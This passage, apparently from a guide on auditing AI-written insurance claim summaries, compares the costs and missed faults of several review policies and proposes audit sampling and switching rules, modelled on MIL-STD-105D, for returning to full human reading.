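| Every summary | 1,000 | 4.0 | $4,000 |
| Flagged summaries | 67 | 5.6 | $2,934 |
| Flagged summaries and 50 passed ones | 117 | 5.5 | $2,991 |
| None | 0 | 20.0 | $10,000 |

The random sample of 50 catches almost no faults and adds $57 to the cost, but that is a low price for learning whether the figures in the table are still accurate. Reading every summary lets the fewest faults through. Each extra fault it catches costs about $1,170 in reading time, so it becomes the better choice if a miss costs more than that. The insurer should also read every summary for a while after each major change to the model, because the old figures may no longer apply.

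A randomised comparison like the MASAI trial would give better evidence than this table. The insurer could assign half of its claims to full reading and half to flagged reading, then compare the faults that later come to light. But distinguishing 5.6 faults per 1,000 from 4 would take about 29,000 claims in each group, or more than a year and a half at 100 claims a day. For most organisations, a trial would detect only a large deterioration, and they would need an audit sample to detect smaller ones.

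The insurer also needs to decide in advance when to return to fuller inspection. Brown and Rutemiller describe long-standing industrial rules for this in MIL-STD-105D, a US military standard for inspecting deliveries in batches. If inspectors reject two of five consecutive batches, they switch to a stricter test. They may return to the normal test after accepting five batches in a row, but they must stop sampling if the stricter test continues for ten batches. After ten accepted batches with very few defects, they may take smaller samples.

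A similar rule for the insurer might be to read everything again if auditors find two or more faults in one week's sample of 50. If 0.2% of passed summaries are faulty and auditors catch 80% of those, this would happen by chance only about once every five and a half years. If the fault rate among passed summaries jumped to 5%, the insurer would detect it within a week about 60% of the time and within two weeks about 84% of the time. A single fault in a week's sample is a weaker sign because the insurer should expect one about every three months, but someone should still find out what caused it.
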